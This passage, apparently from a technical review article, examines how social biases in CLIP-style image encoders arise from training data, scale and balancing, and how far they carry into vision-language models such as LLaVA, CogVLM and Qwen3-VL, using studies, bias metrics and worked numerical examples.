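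Retraining gives more direct evidence about the effects of filters. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) made three English datasets of 5 billion image-text pairs each. They selected one with CLIP, one with their own classifier and one at random, then trained the same type of model on each. The CLIP filter gave the best results on standard benchmarks, which mostly reflect Western life. Models trained on either filtered dataset did worse on tests of cultural diversity than those trained on the random sample, and filtering could also hurt results on fairness measures.

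Since the models differed only in their data, the filters must have caused most of this loss. However, that study's fairness measures mainly test how well a model recognises objects from different world regions and from homes with different incomes. The experiment shows that filters can discard useful pictures from less represented places, but not that they strengthen stereotypes about nurses or criminals.

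### Larger encoders have opposite effects in two families

Ghate and colleagues found no overall effect of model size, but an average can hide opposite effects in different models. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, which use the same contrastive objective. They tested a smaller encoder (ViT-B/32) and a larger one (ViT-L/14) from each family. The OpenCLIP models came in versions trained on 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs.

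In a test similar to Radford and colleagues' crime-label experiment, Al Sahili and colleagues used photographs from FairFace, the portrait collection used to train the classifier of the same name, and from PATA, which shows people in settings such as offices and laboratories. They measured the gap between two groups by "max skew", which is the higher rate divided by the lower rate, minus 1. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of the other as criminal, the skew is 0.5. For race, they averaged the skew over all pairs of groups.

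| Training data | Photographs | Gender skew, smaller → larger encoder | Race skew, smaller → larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400M | FairFace | 1.19 → 0.23 | 1.81 → 5.28 |
| OpenAI, 400M | PATA | 1.09 → 0.20 | 3.59 → 1.54 |
| LAION, 400M | FairFace | 0.45 → 2.18 | 1.64 → 2.76 |
| LAION, 400M | PATA | 1.86 → 3.10 | 0.69 → 2.18 |
| LAION, 2B | FairFace | 1.07 → 2.65 | 1.30 → 4.02 |
| LAION, 2B | PATA | 1.98 → 1.24 | 1.34 → 4.64 |

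The larger encoder had much less gender skew than the smaller one in OpenAI's models, but more in the OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, except on PATA after training on 2 billion pairs. Al Sahili and colleagues argue that the data must explain the difference, because the training objective was the same. A larger encoder has more capacity to learn the patterns in its data. If LAION's captions link gender with crime more strongly than OpenAI's do, a larger OpenCLIP model would be able to learn that link more fully. In OpenAI's models, the extra capacity might instead help the model learn other features of the photographs.

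This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it against the company's data. The larger encoder also uses smaller image patches (14 pixels wide instead of 32) and received higher-resolution images in this study, so size was not the only difference. The study also had only one trained model for each combination, so we can't tell from it how much the skew would vary between repeats of the same training run.

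Because skew is a relative measure, it also exaggerates differences when few people receive a label. On FairFace, the larger OpenAI model gave crime labels to 13% of the faces, about four times the 3% labeled by the larger LAION-400M model. If the faces are split equally between men and women, the OpenAI model's skew of 0.23 corresponds to rates of about 14.3% for one gender and 11.7% for the other. The LAION model's skew of 2.18 corresponds to about 4.6% and 1.4%. The gap is roughly 3 percentage points in both models.

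Changing the dataset changed the gender skew, but not in a consistent direction. With the larger encoder, the LAION-400M model had far more gender skew than the OpenAI model on both FairFace and PATA. With the smaller encoder, the LAION-400M model had less skew on FairFace and more on PATA. The paper is inconsistent on this point, since LAION gives better gender fairness according to its abstract and worse according to its results section.

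### When only the encoder grows

Sarridis and colleagues isolated the effect of model size more carefully when they compared 194 models from the OpenCLIP collection. They studied spurious correlations, which are misleading cues that often accompany the right answer. Only one of their two bias tests involves people. In that test, CelebA, models classify whether a celebrity has blond hair. Blond men are rare in the dataset, so a model that relies on gender as a cue for hair colour will often misclassify them. In the other test, UrbanCars, models classify a car as an urban or a country type. The images show cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds next to objects such as traffic lights and cows, so the background and the object can both suggest the wrong type.

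For both tests, Sarridis and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. They correlated it with model size and dataset size using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. They also found 11 sets of models that differed in encoder size but shared a model family, dataset, patch size and image resolution, which gave 26 comparisons between a smaller encoder and a larger one.

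| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with dataset size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger encoder | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

Larger encoders were better at ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, but they did not reliably resist misleading cues. On CelebA, larger encoders tended to score higher, but the matched comparisons show a slight average decline with size. The larger models probably did better overall because developers also tend to give them better data, or because they use smaller patches. On UrbanCars, the changes with size varied widely. Four encoders trained on LAION-2B scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from smallest to largest, so the dataset alone cannot explain a gap of almost 30 points.

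Even matched models can differ in ways that a comparison overlooks. One set contains encoders from Google's SigLIP 2 family, and the smallest of them scored 82.4% on UrbanCars, while the next size up scored 34.4%. But the smallest SigLIP 2 encoders also had an extra round of training on examples that a larger model had helped to select (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, *SigLIP 2*, 2025). The gap in scores may reflect that extra training as much as the difference in size.

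The same problem affects Sarridis and colleagues' claim that curation alone raised worst-group accuracy by 25 points. On UrbanCars, models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7%, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which is similar in size but unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. The two groups of models also belong to different families and used different training recipes, so curation may not explain the whole gap. Models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another curated dataset of about the same size, averaged only 49.7%, lower than those trained on the unfiltered data.

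Models trained on DFN-5B had the best average worst-group accuracy on CelebA in this study, at 86.2%, although DFN data did badly in Ghate and colleagues' regression. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of bias. A model can identify a blond man's hair colour correctly and still place some groups closer to pleasant words than others.

### More data with the same composition

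In Al Sahili and colleagues' comparison, moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B raised the skew in crime labels in six of eight cases, so more training data does not necessarily dilute stereotypes. Not every measure got worse, although the paper suggests otherwise. On FairFace, the gender skew for negative adjectives about warmth fell from 0.50 to 0.34 in the smaller encoder and from 0.84 to 0.63 in the larger. The comparison changes both the amount of data and its content, because LAION-2B has a different mix of material, including more hateful captions.

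Wang and colleagues varied the size of the training data while keeping its composition nearly the same. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion from them. They trained encoders of three sizes on each dataset. To keep computation equal, they had every model process 100 billion examples, so the models trained on the smallest dataset went through it 100 times.

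One test of default skew measured whether each model preferred the label "Male" or "Female" for random ImageNet pictures. The models chose "Male" for 83 to 88% of the pictures, with no consistent change as the training dataset grew. A second test gave the models portraits of men and women with pairs of job titles, such as "nurse" and "doctor" or "secretary" and "manager". Training on a hundred times more data did not weaken the association between gender and occupation.

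The data account predicts this result. If 90% of the nurses in the full dataset are women, about 90% of those in a random sample will be women, and a model can learn the same association from either. Extra data helped where the smaller datasets had too few examples, such as in recognising objects and places from less represented cultures, but a billion pairs already contain plenty of examples that associate women with nursing.

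### Balancing the data before training

To change the proportions rather than the amount, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP THE BIAS*, trained more than 150 CLIP models on original and balanced versions of WebLI, Google's collection of web images and captions. This earlier study is still the most direct test of whether balancing the data removes bias. They began by separating two properties of a dataset:

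$$\text{representation bias} = \max_k\,|\pi_k - E[s_k]|$$

$$\text{association bias} = \max_{k,r}\,|E[y_r \mid s_k = 1] - E[y_r \mid s_k = 0]|$$

In these formulas, $s_k$ is 1 if an example shows group k and 0 if it doesn't, $\pi_k$ is the target share for that group, and $y_r$ is 1 if the example shows occupation r. E means the average. Representation bias measures dataset imbalance, and association bias measures stereotyping. The earlier example of 500 men and 500 women, with 10 male and 90 female nurses, has a representation bias of 0 if the target is an even split. Its association bias is 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16, because 18% of the women and 2% of the men are nurses.

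The definitions for a model use the model's probabilities instead of these counts. A model has representation bias if it assigns one gender a higher probability on average. When the pictures contain no evidence about gender, this is a default skew toward that gender. A model has association bias if it assigns an occupation a higher probability for one group than for another.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced the data by giving each example a weight q between 0 and 1, which determined how likely they were to keep it. If every picture shows one man or one woman, s is 1 for women and π is the target share of women, the weights must satisfy two conditions:

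$$E[q(s-\pi)] = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[q(s-\pi)\,y_r] = 0 \text{ for every occupation } r$$

The first condition requires women to make up the target share of all the examples kept, and the second requires the same share within every occupation. In the nurse dataset, one solution is to keep all 10 male nurses, 10 of the 90 female nurses, and 410 other people of each gender. This removes 160 of the 1,000 pictures, half of them female nurses. In WebLI, where many pictures show no people, the method kept 90% of the examples. The researchers inferred gender and occupation with an image classifier and a search for words in the captions, so any mistakes in those labels made the balancing less accurate.

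### Proxies for gender

Balancing the numbers of men and women in an occupation may not be enough, because a model can also learn associations indirectly, as in the earlier example of hospital wards. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of pilots. Even if the balanced data show equal numbers of male and female pilots, a model may still associate pilots with men, because cockpits resemble machines, which may appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data. Things that create such indirect links are called proxies.

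In a second version of the balanced data, they therefore also removed the correlations between gender and a list of proxies suggested by a language model, including computers, briefcases, tools and scrubs. This version reduced the models' default skew more than balancing gender and occupation alone, but it was less effective against associations between gender and occupation. This is probably because the method had to satisfy many more conditions at once, and meeting some more closely meant meeting others less closely. The researchers also warn that an incomplete list of proxies can sometimes strengthen the dependence it is meant to remove.

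Models trained on balanced data labelled portraits as "man" or "woman" about as well as the others did, so balancing did not work by making the models unable to recognise gender.

### Default skew changes faster than associations

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues split training into two stages to see how quickly models learn and unlearn bias. Some models trained on the original data first and then the balanced data, and others did the reverse. The first stage took either 10% or 90% of training.

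Default skew depended mostly on whichever data came last. Even after 90% of training on the original data, a model could lose much of its preference for men during the final 10% on balanced data. Returning to the original data for the last 10% brought the preference back. Associations between gender and occupation changed more slowly and depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whether it came first or last.

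One possible reason is that changing a general preference for "man" over "woman" takes only a small overall shift in the model's vectors, while occupational stereotypes involve many separate links. The study did not test this explanation. In practice, a developer can reduce default skew in a finished CLIP model with a short period of further training, but using balanced data from the start is better for weakening occupational stereotypes.

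### Less bias, but not fair behaviour

Balancing also changed the models' performance, improving image classification on average but making them worse at matching images with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced both changes to the many pictures of people their method removed. People rarely appear in classification tests but appear in over 40% of the pictures in COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. When the researchers dropped pictures of people at random, without balancing, they got the same pattern.

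The loss in performance disappeared in a larger experiment with SigLIP that also filtered the data for quality. With balancing, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO images whose correct caption ranked in the model's top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. To measure the remaining bias, the researchers picked one picture of a man and one of a woman at random and had the model choose which person had a given job. They calculated how much more often it chose one gender than the other, and reported the occupation with the largest gap.

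| Test pictures | Largest gap, original data | Largest gap, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, a gap of 38.8 percentage points means that the model chose one gender about 69% of the time and the other 31%. After the researchers balanced the training data, the split was about 65% to 35%. This drop supports the view that bias comes from the training data, but most of the gap remained. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is not enough for fair behaviour in later use, and that developers should combine it with methods that act during or after training.

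The remaining bias may still come from the data, because the labels contained mistakes, the list of proxies was incomplete, and the method allowed a small amount of imbalance. A model trained on perfectly balanced data might be even less biased, but nobody has been able to build such a dataset from the web, where almost anything in a picture could be a proxy for gender.

Google has since applied the method to the training data for SigLIP 2, a set of encoders that it released to the public. Tschannen and colleagues reported that SigLIP 2 was fairer than the original SigLIP. Their result shows that balancing can be part of a competitive training recipe. But they also added a captioning objective, changed the mix of languages and trained the encoder to predict hidden parts of images, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from balancing.

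Most of these studies measure CLIP-style encoders before developers train them further or join them to a language model, so the results may not predict bias in the finished system. *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of how social bias carries over from CLIP to other tasks, cites conflicting results. In one earlier study, bias from pretraining had no effect on later behaviour. In another, it affected vision models only when the data for further training were scarce or biased.

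## Whether combined models inherit the biases of their pretrained parts

An image encoder's stereotypes can reach an LVLM's users only if they pass through the connector and the language model. The language model may add stereotypes of its own, and further training may weaken or strengthen both. In an early study of which stereotypes remain, Jiang and colleagues tested three open LVLMs and concluded that the models' stereotypes probably come from both their training data and their pretrained parts.

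| LVLM | Image encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | Vicuna 7B |
| CogVLM | EVA-CLIP | Vicuna 7B |
| MiniGPT-v2 | EVA | LLaMA 2 chat 7B |

### Choosing a face and choosing a word

Their framework, ModSCAN, has two tests. In the face test, a model receives two cropped faces side by side, one of a man and one of a woman of the same race and similar age, and must locate "the nurse". The crops leave out uniforms and workplaces, so there is no right answer. The researchers used 2,604 such pairs with ten occupations, ten descriptions such as "person stealing", and 14 traits such as "bookworm". To test for racial bias, they paired faces of the same gender but different races.

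In the word test, the picture shows a scene without people, such as a mountain or a messy room, and the model completes a sentence about an unseen person. For the trait "loves outdoors", the sentence is "The person who climbs this mountain is a", followed by the words "male" and "female" in random order. Stable Diffusion generated the scenes, and an object detector removed any that contained people. That left 200 pictures for each of the 14 traits.

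Both tests use the same bias score:

$$S = \frac{R}{Q}\cdot\frac{1}{GK}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left|\,p_{ij}-\frac{1}{G}\,\right|$$

Q is the number of questions and R is the number of answers that name a group. G is the number of groups, K is the number of occupations or traits, and $p_{ij}$ is the share of those answers for item j that name group i. If a model chooses the man 80% of the time for a single occupation, the shares for the man and the woman are each 0.3 away from an even split, so S is 0.3. If only half of its answers name a gender, S falls to 0.15.

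The gender score ranges from 0 to 0.5. Jiang and colleagues give the same range for race, but with four race words to choose from, the race score cannot exceed 0.375, the score of a model that always picks the same word. On the word test, LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.139 for gender and 0.277 for race, or 28% and 74% of the respective maximums.

On the face test, the gender scores for occupations were 0.326 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.357 for MiniGPT-v2 and 0.378 for CogVLM. This means the models chose the favoured gender for each occupation 83 to 88% of the time on average. For every occupation except therapist, the favoured gender was also the majority in US employment figures. These associations are strong, but the face test can't show which component they came from, because it depends on both the encoder to represent the faces and the language model to interpret the word "nurse".

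### The blank-image test

On the word test, MiniGPT-v2 and CogVLM usually chose a man as the owner of a car, whether the car was luxurious or falling apart. This looks more like a general tendency to choose men than a stereotype about wealth. To check, Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with a plain white image. The table shows the percentage of "male" answers minus the percentage of "female" answers, first for the blank image and then for real scenes.

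| The person who … | MiniGPT-v2 | CogVLM | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| climbs this mountain | +50.5 → +51.5 | +100 → +100 | +62 → +100 |
| prepares this meal | 0 → −6 | +4 → −33.5 | −68 → −9 |
| comes here to exercise | 0 → +1.5 | +4 → +95.5 | −6 → +66 |
| owns this car (luxury) | 0 → +82 | +4 → +93 | −6 → +19 |
| owns this car (dilapidated) | 0 → +54.5 | +4 → +96 | −6 → −1 |
| enjoys this room (full of books) | +50.5 → +23 | +4 → +28 | −6 → −6 |
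| owns this building (luxury villa) | 0 → +20 | +4 → +7 | +33 → +7 |
| **Bias score, all 14 traits** | 0.018 → 0.125 | 0.053 → 0.233 | 0.091 → 0.139 |

All three models had higher scores with real pictures than with blank ones. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the pretrained language models already have some skew and that the picture adds to it. However, CogVLM had no general preference for men when the image was blank. Two-thirds of its blank-image score came from the sentence about climbing a mountain, which the model associates with men whatever the picture shows. Its preference for male car owners appeared only with a picture of a car.

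For some traits, the picture reduced the gender skew. LLaVA-1.5 preferred a woman by 68 percentage points for "The person who prepares this meal" (the trait "foodie") when the image was blank, but by only 9 points when it showed food. Its preference for men as the owners of a villa or a hut also nearly disappeared. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that pictures of elaborate food suggest a restaurant chef, whom the model may associate with men. The two opposite stereotypes would then partly cancel out.

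The difference between 0.139 and 0.091 does not measure the picture's contribution to LLaVA's bias, because the score ignores direction. Most of the 0.091 came from the sentences about meals, mountains and buildings, whereas with real pictures most of the bias was in other traits.

The smallest gaps in the table may not reflect real preferences. If the researchers ran each sentence 200 times with the blank image, as they did with real scenes, a gap of 6 points means 106 answers for women and 94 for men, which could easily be chance. LLaVA had exactly this gap for ten of the 14 traits, which together used seven different sentences. Its answers may have depended on something those sentences had in common, such as the order in which "male" and "female" appeared.

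MiniGPT-v2's low scores are also hard to interpret. With real pictures, excluding answers that name no gender raises its score from 0.125 to 0.245, so only about half of its answers named one. Its blank-image score of 0.018 is not corrected in this way, so it may partly reflect a failure to answer.

A blank image also doesn't isolate the pretrained language model, because the encoder still turns the image into visual tokens and instruction training has already changed LLaVA's copy of Vicuna. A more direct test would give the same sentences to the original Vicuna. *VIGNETTE* (2025) removed the image entirely when testing LLaMA-3.2, a large vision-language model from Meta, but it also used the language model from the finished system. In questions about decision-making, the model selected British, Scottish and Hispanic people more often with pictures, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani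 people more often without them.

### Does a shared language model produce similar answers?

LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM both use Vicuna, so if they inherited their stereotypes from it, they should give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues measured how often each pair of models gave the same answer to the same question.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM | MiniGPT-v2 and CogVLM | LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 |
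|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, gender (occupations) | 80.6% | 81.8% | 77.4% |
| Faces, race (occupations) | 62.8% | 62.7% | 59.5% |
| Words, gender | 45.2% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| Words, race | 45.9% | 36.5% | 53.6% |

The gender results on the word test fit the explanation, since the two models with Vicuna, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, agreed most. But MiniGPT-v2 often gave answers without a gender, which would have lowered its agreement with the other two whatever language model it used. For race, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 agreed most, although they have different language models. Both tended to choose "White", while CogVLM leaned towards "Black".

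On the face test for gender, MiniGPT-v2 and CogVLM agreed with each other more than either did with LLaVA-1.5. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because both can mark a person's location with a box, which LLaVA-1.5 cannot do. Their related image encoders would explain the result equally well. With only three models, each pair differs in too many ways to attribute a similarity to one component.

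The researchers also suggest that Vicuna may explain why LLaVA-1.5 (0.204) and CogVLM (0.221) had higher average bias scores than MiniGPT-v2 (0.190). But excluding answers that named no group raises MiniGPT-v2's average to 0.214, which is higher than LLaVA-1.5's.

When all three models chose the same face, their choices were even more stereotyped, with a score of 0.434 for gender and occupations. This is weaker evidence of a common source than it seems, because looking only at unanimous choices exaggerates a preference even when the models are independent. If three independent models each chose the man 80% of the time, all three would choose the man in 51.2% of cases and the woman in 0.8%, so men would make up 98% of their unanimous choices.

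### The captions that train the connector

To look for bias in the training data, Jiang and colleagues counted gendered words in LCS-558K, the set of about 558,000 image-text pairs used to align LLaVA-1.5's encoder with its language model. Overall it contains slightly more female words (30,958) than male ones (27,837). The balance differs by occupation:

| Word | Entries with the word | Male words in them | Female words in them |
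|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 653 | 43 | 104 |
| Cook | 2,041 | 49 | 80 |
| Chef | 281 | 34 | 24 |
| Pilot | 246 | 38 | 25 |
| Housekeeper | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Flight attendant | 6 | 1 | 1 |

LLaVA-1.5 associated nurses and housekeepers with women, as the data did. Many of the other counts are too small to be reliable. "Stealing", for example, gets the highest possible bias score because it appears in three entries with two male words and no female ones. A gendered word may also describe someone else in the caption, such as a nurse's patient.

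Even a close match would not show that LLaVA learned its stereotypes from this set. Its encoder and language model were pretrained on other data, and both may have learned the same stereotypes there. The captions could still teach the connector to pass on some signals about gender more strongly than others. To test this, researchers would need to retrain the connector on edited captions, which this study did not do.

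### Bias carries over when the encoder works alone

The evidence for inheritance is clearer when people use an encoder without further training, for example to search a collection of images. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested two of OpenAI's CLIP models and Salesforce's BLIP-2 in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, a separate study from the comparison of 131 CLIP models.

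One experiment used 1,000 face pictures for each of six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. For each picture, the researchers measured how much closer its vector lay to those of 25 very positive words than to those of 25 very negative ones. They then used the model to find the 500 sentences closest to the picture among about 20,000 of the form "This is the word happy", and averaged people's ratings of how pleasant the words in those sentences were. They correlated the two measures across the pictures in each group.

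The correlation averaged 0.81, meaning that pictures whose vectors lay closer to negative words also tended to retrieve more negative sentences. Across all 114 analyses, which included searches in both directions, the average was 0.83. Some of those analyses involved no social groups, but the four experiments on social bias had similar averages, between 0.78 and 0.91.

Much of this agreement follows from the method. Suppose a picture has a cosine similarity of 0.26 with the sentence for "abusive" and 0.22 with the sentence for "happy". The association test compares these numbers, and the search ranks the sentences by the same numbers, so both measures come out more negative. Ghate and colleagues point out that the link still varied: when they searched for pictures using group names, BLIP-2's correlation was 0.51 for Asian men and 0.86 for White women. The result therefore has some practical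 use in showing how well a test on 50 words predicts a much larger search. But the researchers acknowledge that it does not fully establish causation, and it does not show what happens after a developer adds a connector and a language model.

### Ten encoders joined to the same language model

*From Global to Local* tested that next step, starting with 29 CLIP models. It found that their measured bias depended on which pictures the researchers used. The researchers divided a set of photographs into groups with similar content, then ranked the models by gender bias within each group and across the whole set. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.59 for pictures with watermarks, but −0.01 for sports and −0.12 for guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures of guitars. Some of these groups may have contained little more than a hundred pictures,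 so chance probably explains part of the disagreement.

The researchers then chose ten CLIP models with similar general accuracy but different levels of bias, and joined each one to Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft. They trained only the connector, using the same data and settings each time, so the CLIP encoder was the main difference between the resulting LVLMs.

They measured bias before and after joining the parts. One measure compares how well a model performs on different groups. Each group's performance is divided by the total over all groups to give a share $p_a$, and the measure is

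$$\text{KL} = \sum_a p_a \log\frac{p_a}{1/G}$$

This measure is zero when the model performs equally well on all G groups. If CLIP finds the correct caption for 60% of pictures of men and 40% of pictures of women, the value is about 0.02. For the LVLMs, the researchers applied the same formula to accuracy on questions about images and to caption quality. They used other measures to test whether the models associated groups with particular descriptions or answers.

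None of the 28 correlations between an encoder's bias and the LVLM's bias was statistically significant. The strongest, between ethnicity bias in the encoder and skin-tone bias in the LVLM, was 0.61 (p = 0.06). The direction of the bias did not reliably carry over either. An encoder that performed better on people with lighter skin could be part of an LVLM that performed better on people with darker skin.

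With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. It also compared different abilities, such as finding a caption and answering a question. An encoder might strongly associate nursing with women without being less accurate overall on questions about men.

### Do the encoders become alike?

*From Global to Local* explains this by proposing that every connector has to produce inputs that suit the same frozen language model. With enough training, the image representations should become similar, whichever encoder they came from. To test this, the researchers calculated the similarity between every pair of images within each model and compared these similarities across models. The average agreement between models was 0.940 for the original encoders and 0.994 after the connectors.

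This suggests that the models became more alike, but the measure is not very sensitive. Suppose one model gives three pairs of images similarities of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, and another gives the same pairs 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95. The models rank the pairs in opposite order, yet their agreement on this measure is 0.999. If a connector makes all image vectors point in roughly the same direction, agreement will be high even when the remaining differences between images, which may include those related to gender, do not match across models. The evidence is therefore too weak to support the paper's conclusion that pretraining bias becomes largely irrelevant.

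The explanation also depends on the language model staying fixed, but LLaVA's language model changes in the second stage of training and can adapt to the encoder's output.

The findings on search and on LVLMs are compatible. Ghate and colleagues compared pictures within one encoder, using the same vectors for both measures. The later study compared whole LVLMs, in which the connector and language model had changed how the image information was used. A bias can therefore strongly affect an encoder's search results without predicting which LVLM will be the most biased.

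A missing correlation doesn't rule out inheritance either. Suppose all ten encoders associate nursing with women about equally strongly, and all ten LVLMs recognise female nurses more often than male nurses, by about ten percentage points. Small differences among the encoders might not predict small differences among the LVLMs, even if every LVLM inherited the stereotype. Correlations across models depend on differences between them, so they cannot detect the effect of a bias that all the encoders share. Encoders probably share many biases because they learn from similar web data.

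### Stable bias within model families

Newer LVLMs come in families, with several sizes released under one name. If models in a family have the same pattern of bias at every size, the cause may be something they all share. *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) looked for such patterns in 23 open models from nine families.

Researchers adapted BBQ, a set of questions written without enough information to answer them. In one example, a man and a woman arrive late for a board meeting, and the question is "Who was the secretary?" The right answer is "unknown". The researchers generated ten pictures for each of 12,640 such situations and tried to match the two people in age, gender and race, except where the question was about one of these. They gave the models each question with either the original text or a picture, and measured the share of neutral answers such as "unknown".

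Every model gave fewer neutral answers with pictures, and the share fell by an average of 29 percentage points. When the models chose a person, about 77% of their choices across all the tests matched a human stereotype. Poor vision was not the main cause, since seven models that the researchers checked identified the relevant trait, such as which person looked wealthier, at least 90% of the time. One of them, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, did so 93% of the time but gave neutral answers to fewer than 10% of the questions.

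Within a family, models of different sizes gave neutral answers most often about race and religion and least often about age and physical appearance. Rezaei and colleagues take this stable order as a sign that a family's bias reflects its image encoder and its alignment procedure, the training that fits the parts together and shapes the model's answers.

But the same order appeared across all 23 models, so a particular family's encoder can't explain it. It may come from the questions, or from developers everywhere training models to be more careful about race and religion than about age. Encoders also differ within families. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says the 2B and 4B models use a smaller SigLIP 2 encoder than the larger models do. *InternVL3.5* (2025) lists a 300-million-parameter encoder for most sizes and a 5.5-billion-parameter encoder for the 38B model. If a pattern persists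 across sizes with different encoders, it doesn't depend on one particular encoder, although two encoders from the same developer may share training data.

These two families also allow the reverse comparison, because both start from Qwen3 language models. *Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport* (2026) pairs their 4B models, their 8B models, and Qwen3-VL-32B with InternVL3.5-38B, since the models in each pair share a language model. The table shows the proportion of neutral answers for these pairs.

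| Starting language model | Qwen3-VL, text → picture | InternVL3.5, text → picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5% → 46.7% | 81.4% → 38.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.1% → 58.1% | 85.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% → 79.5% | 90.9% → 38.4% |

The two LVLMs built on Qwen3-32B were almost equally neutral on text but differed by 41 percentage points on pictures. The starting language model alone cannot explain that difference. It might come from the encoder, or from the images, instructions and rewards that each developer used in later training. The 4B models differed by 19 points even on text, probably because later training had changed their language models.

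Models that share an encoder can still behave differently. InternVL3.5-14B and InternVL3.5-30B-A3B both started with the 300-million-parameter encoder, but the 14B model gave neutral answers to 42.7% of the picture questions and the 30B model to 78.5%. The 30B model has a different language model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. So the overall level of bias can vary widely within a family even when the order of the categories stays the same.

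Other model families don't separate the possible causes any better. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training an image encoder from scratch, partly on DataComp, and then training all the parts together. The Qwen2.5-VL models therefore share an encoder design, much of their data and a training procedure. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) points out that models with the same family name can also differ in their encoder, language model, data and alignment procedure.

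Unrelated model families can also show similar biases. In *From Individuals to Interactions*, Xu and Wang (2025) had models write stories about a man and a woman in a picture. They found that the Qwen2.5-VL models were biased in consistent directions and suggested that training data and alignment might be responsible. Both Qwen models used a larger share of warm personality words for women than for men, by about 7 to 8 percentage points. But so did Phi-4-Multimodal and Janus-Pro-7B, which come from other developers.

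## Whether the image side or the language side contributes more

Comparing finished models can't show how much of the bias comes from the image encoder and how much from the language model, because the models differ in too many ways at once. Researchers can instead change one part of a single model, or one of its inputs, and measure how much the bias changes.

The results of these experiments conflict. The image side mattered more in CLIP and the object detector GLIP, while the language side mattered more in LLaVA and Google's open LVLM PaliGemma 2. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the experiments, and some of the published figures don't measure what they appear to measure.

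### Total, direct and indirect effects

Several of these studies use causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a change into a part that passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator, and a part that doesn't. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. The aspirin is the mediator. The drug's total effect is the difference it makes to their health, its indirect effect is the part that comes from the aspirin, and its direct effect is the rest.

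Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this method to language models by treating a part of the model as the mediator. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of the next word being "he" or "she":

$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}$$

The probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, so their ratio, y, was about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the first probability to 31.5% and lowered the second to 2.4%, which increased y to about 13.1. The total effect, defined as the proportional change in y, was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

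To divide this effect, they ran the model under two mixed conditions. Both use the model's activations, the values its parts compute for a given input.

- For the indirect effect, the prompt stays "The nurse said that", but the chosen part of the model takes the activations it had for "The man said that".
- For the direct effect, the prompt changes to "The man said that", but the chosen part keeps its activations from "The nurse said that".

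Suppose the first condition raised y from 0.14 to 0.70. The indirect effect would be 0.70/0.14 − 1 = 4, compared with the total effect of 93, so only a small share of the effect would pass through that part.

Researchers can run a model on the same prompt under every condition, so they can measure these effects for each prompt instead of estimating them by comparing groups. Drug trials compare groups because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it.

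Vig and colleagues also measured an untrained small GPT-2 model with random weights. Its average total effect on prompts about professions was 0.12, compared with 112 for the trained model. The bias therefore came from training, although the mediation analysis only shows where in the model it acts.

GPT-2 processes only text, so the researchers had to change the text. In a vision-language model, researchers can change either the text or the image, and which one they change can determine which side appears to contribute more.

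### Hiding people from an object detector

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) provided the first evidence for the image side in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, a study of GLIP. GLIP takes a picture and a list of object names, and marks each object it finds. It has an image encoder, a text encoder and fusion layers that combine their outputs, but unlike an LVLM, it can't write answers.

They measured bias through false positives, in which the model reports an object that isn't in the picture:

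$$\text{bias} = \sum_{\text{objects}} |FPR_{\text{men}} - FPR_{\text{women}}|$$

FPR is the false positive rate. If GLIP wrongly detects a handbag in 3% of pictures of men and 5% of pictures of women, handbags add 0.02 to the score. On the COCO photographs, the score over 66 objects was 1.434, an average gap of about 2 percentage points per object. GLIP wrongly detected pets and furniture more often in pictures of women, and vehicles more often in pictures of men.

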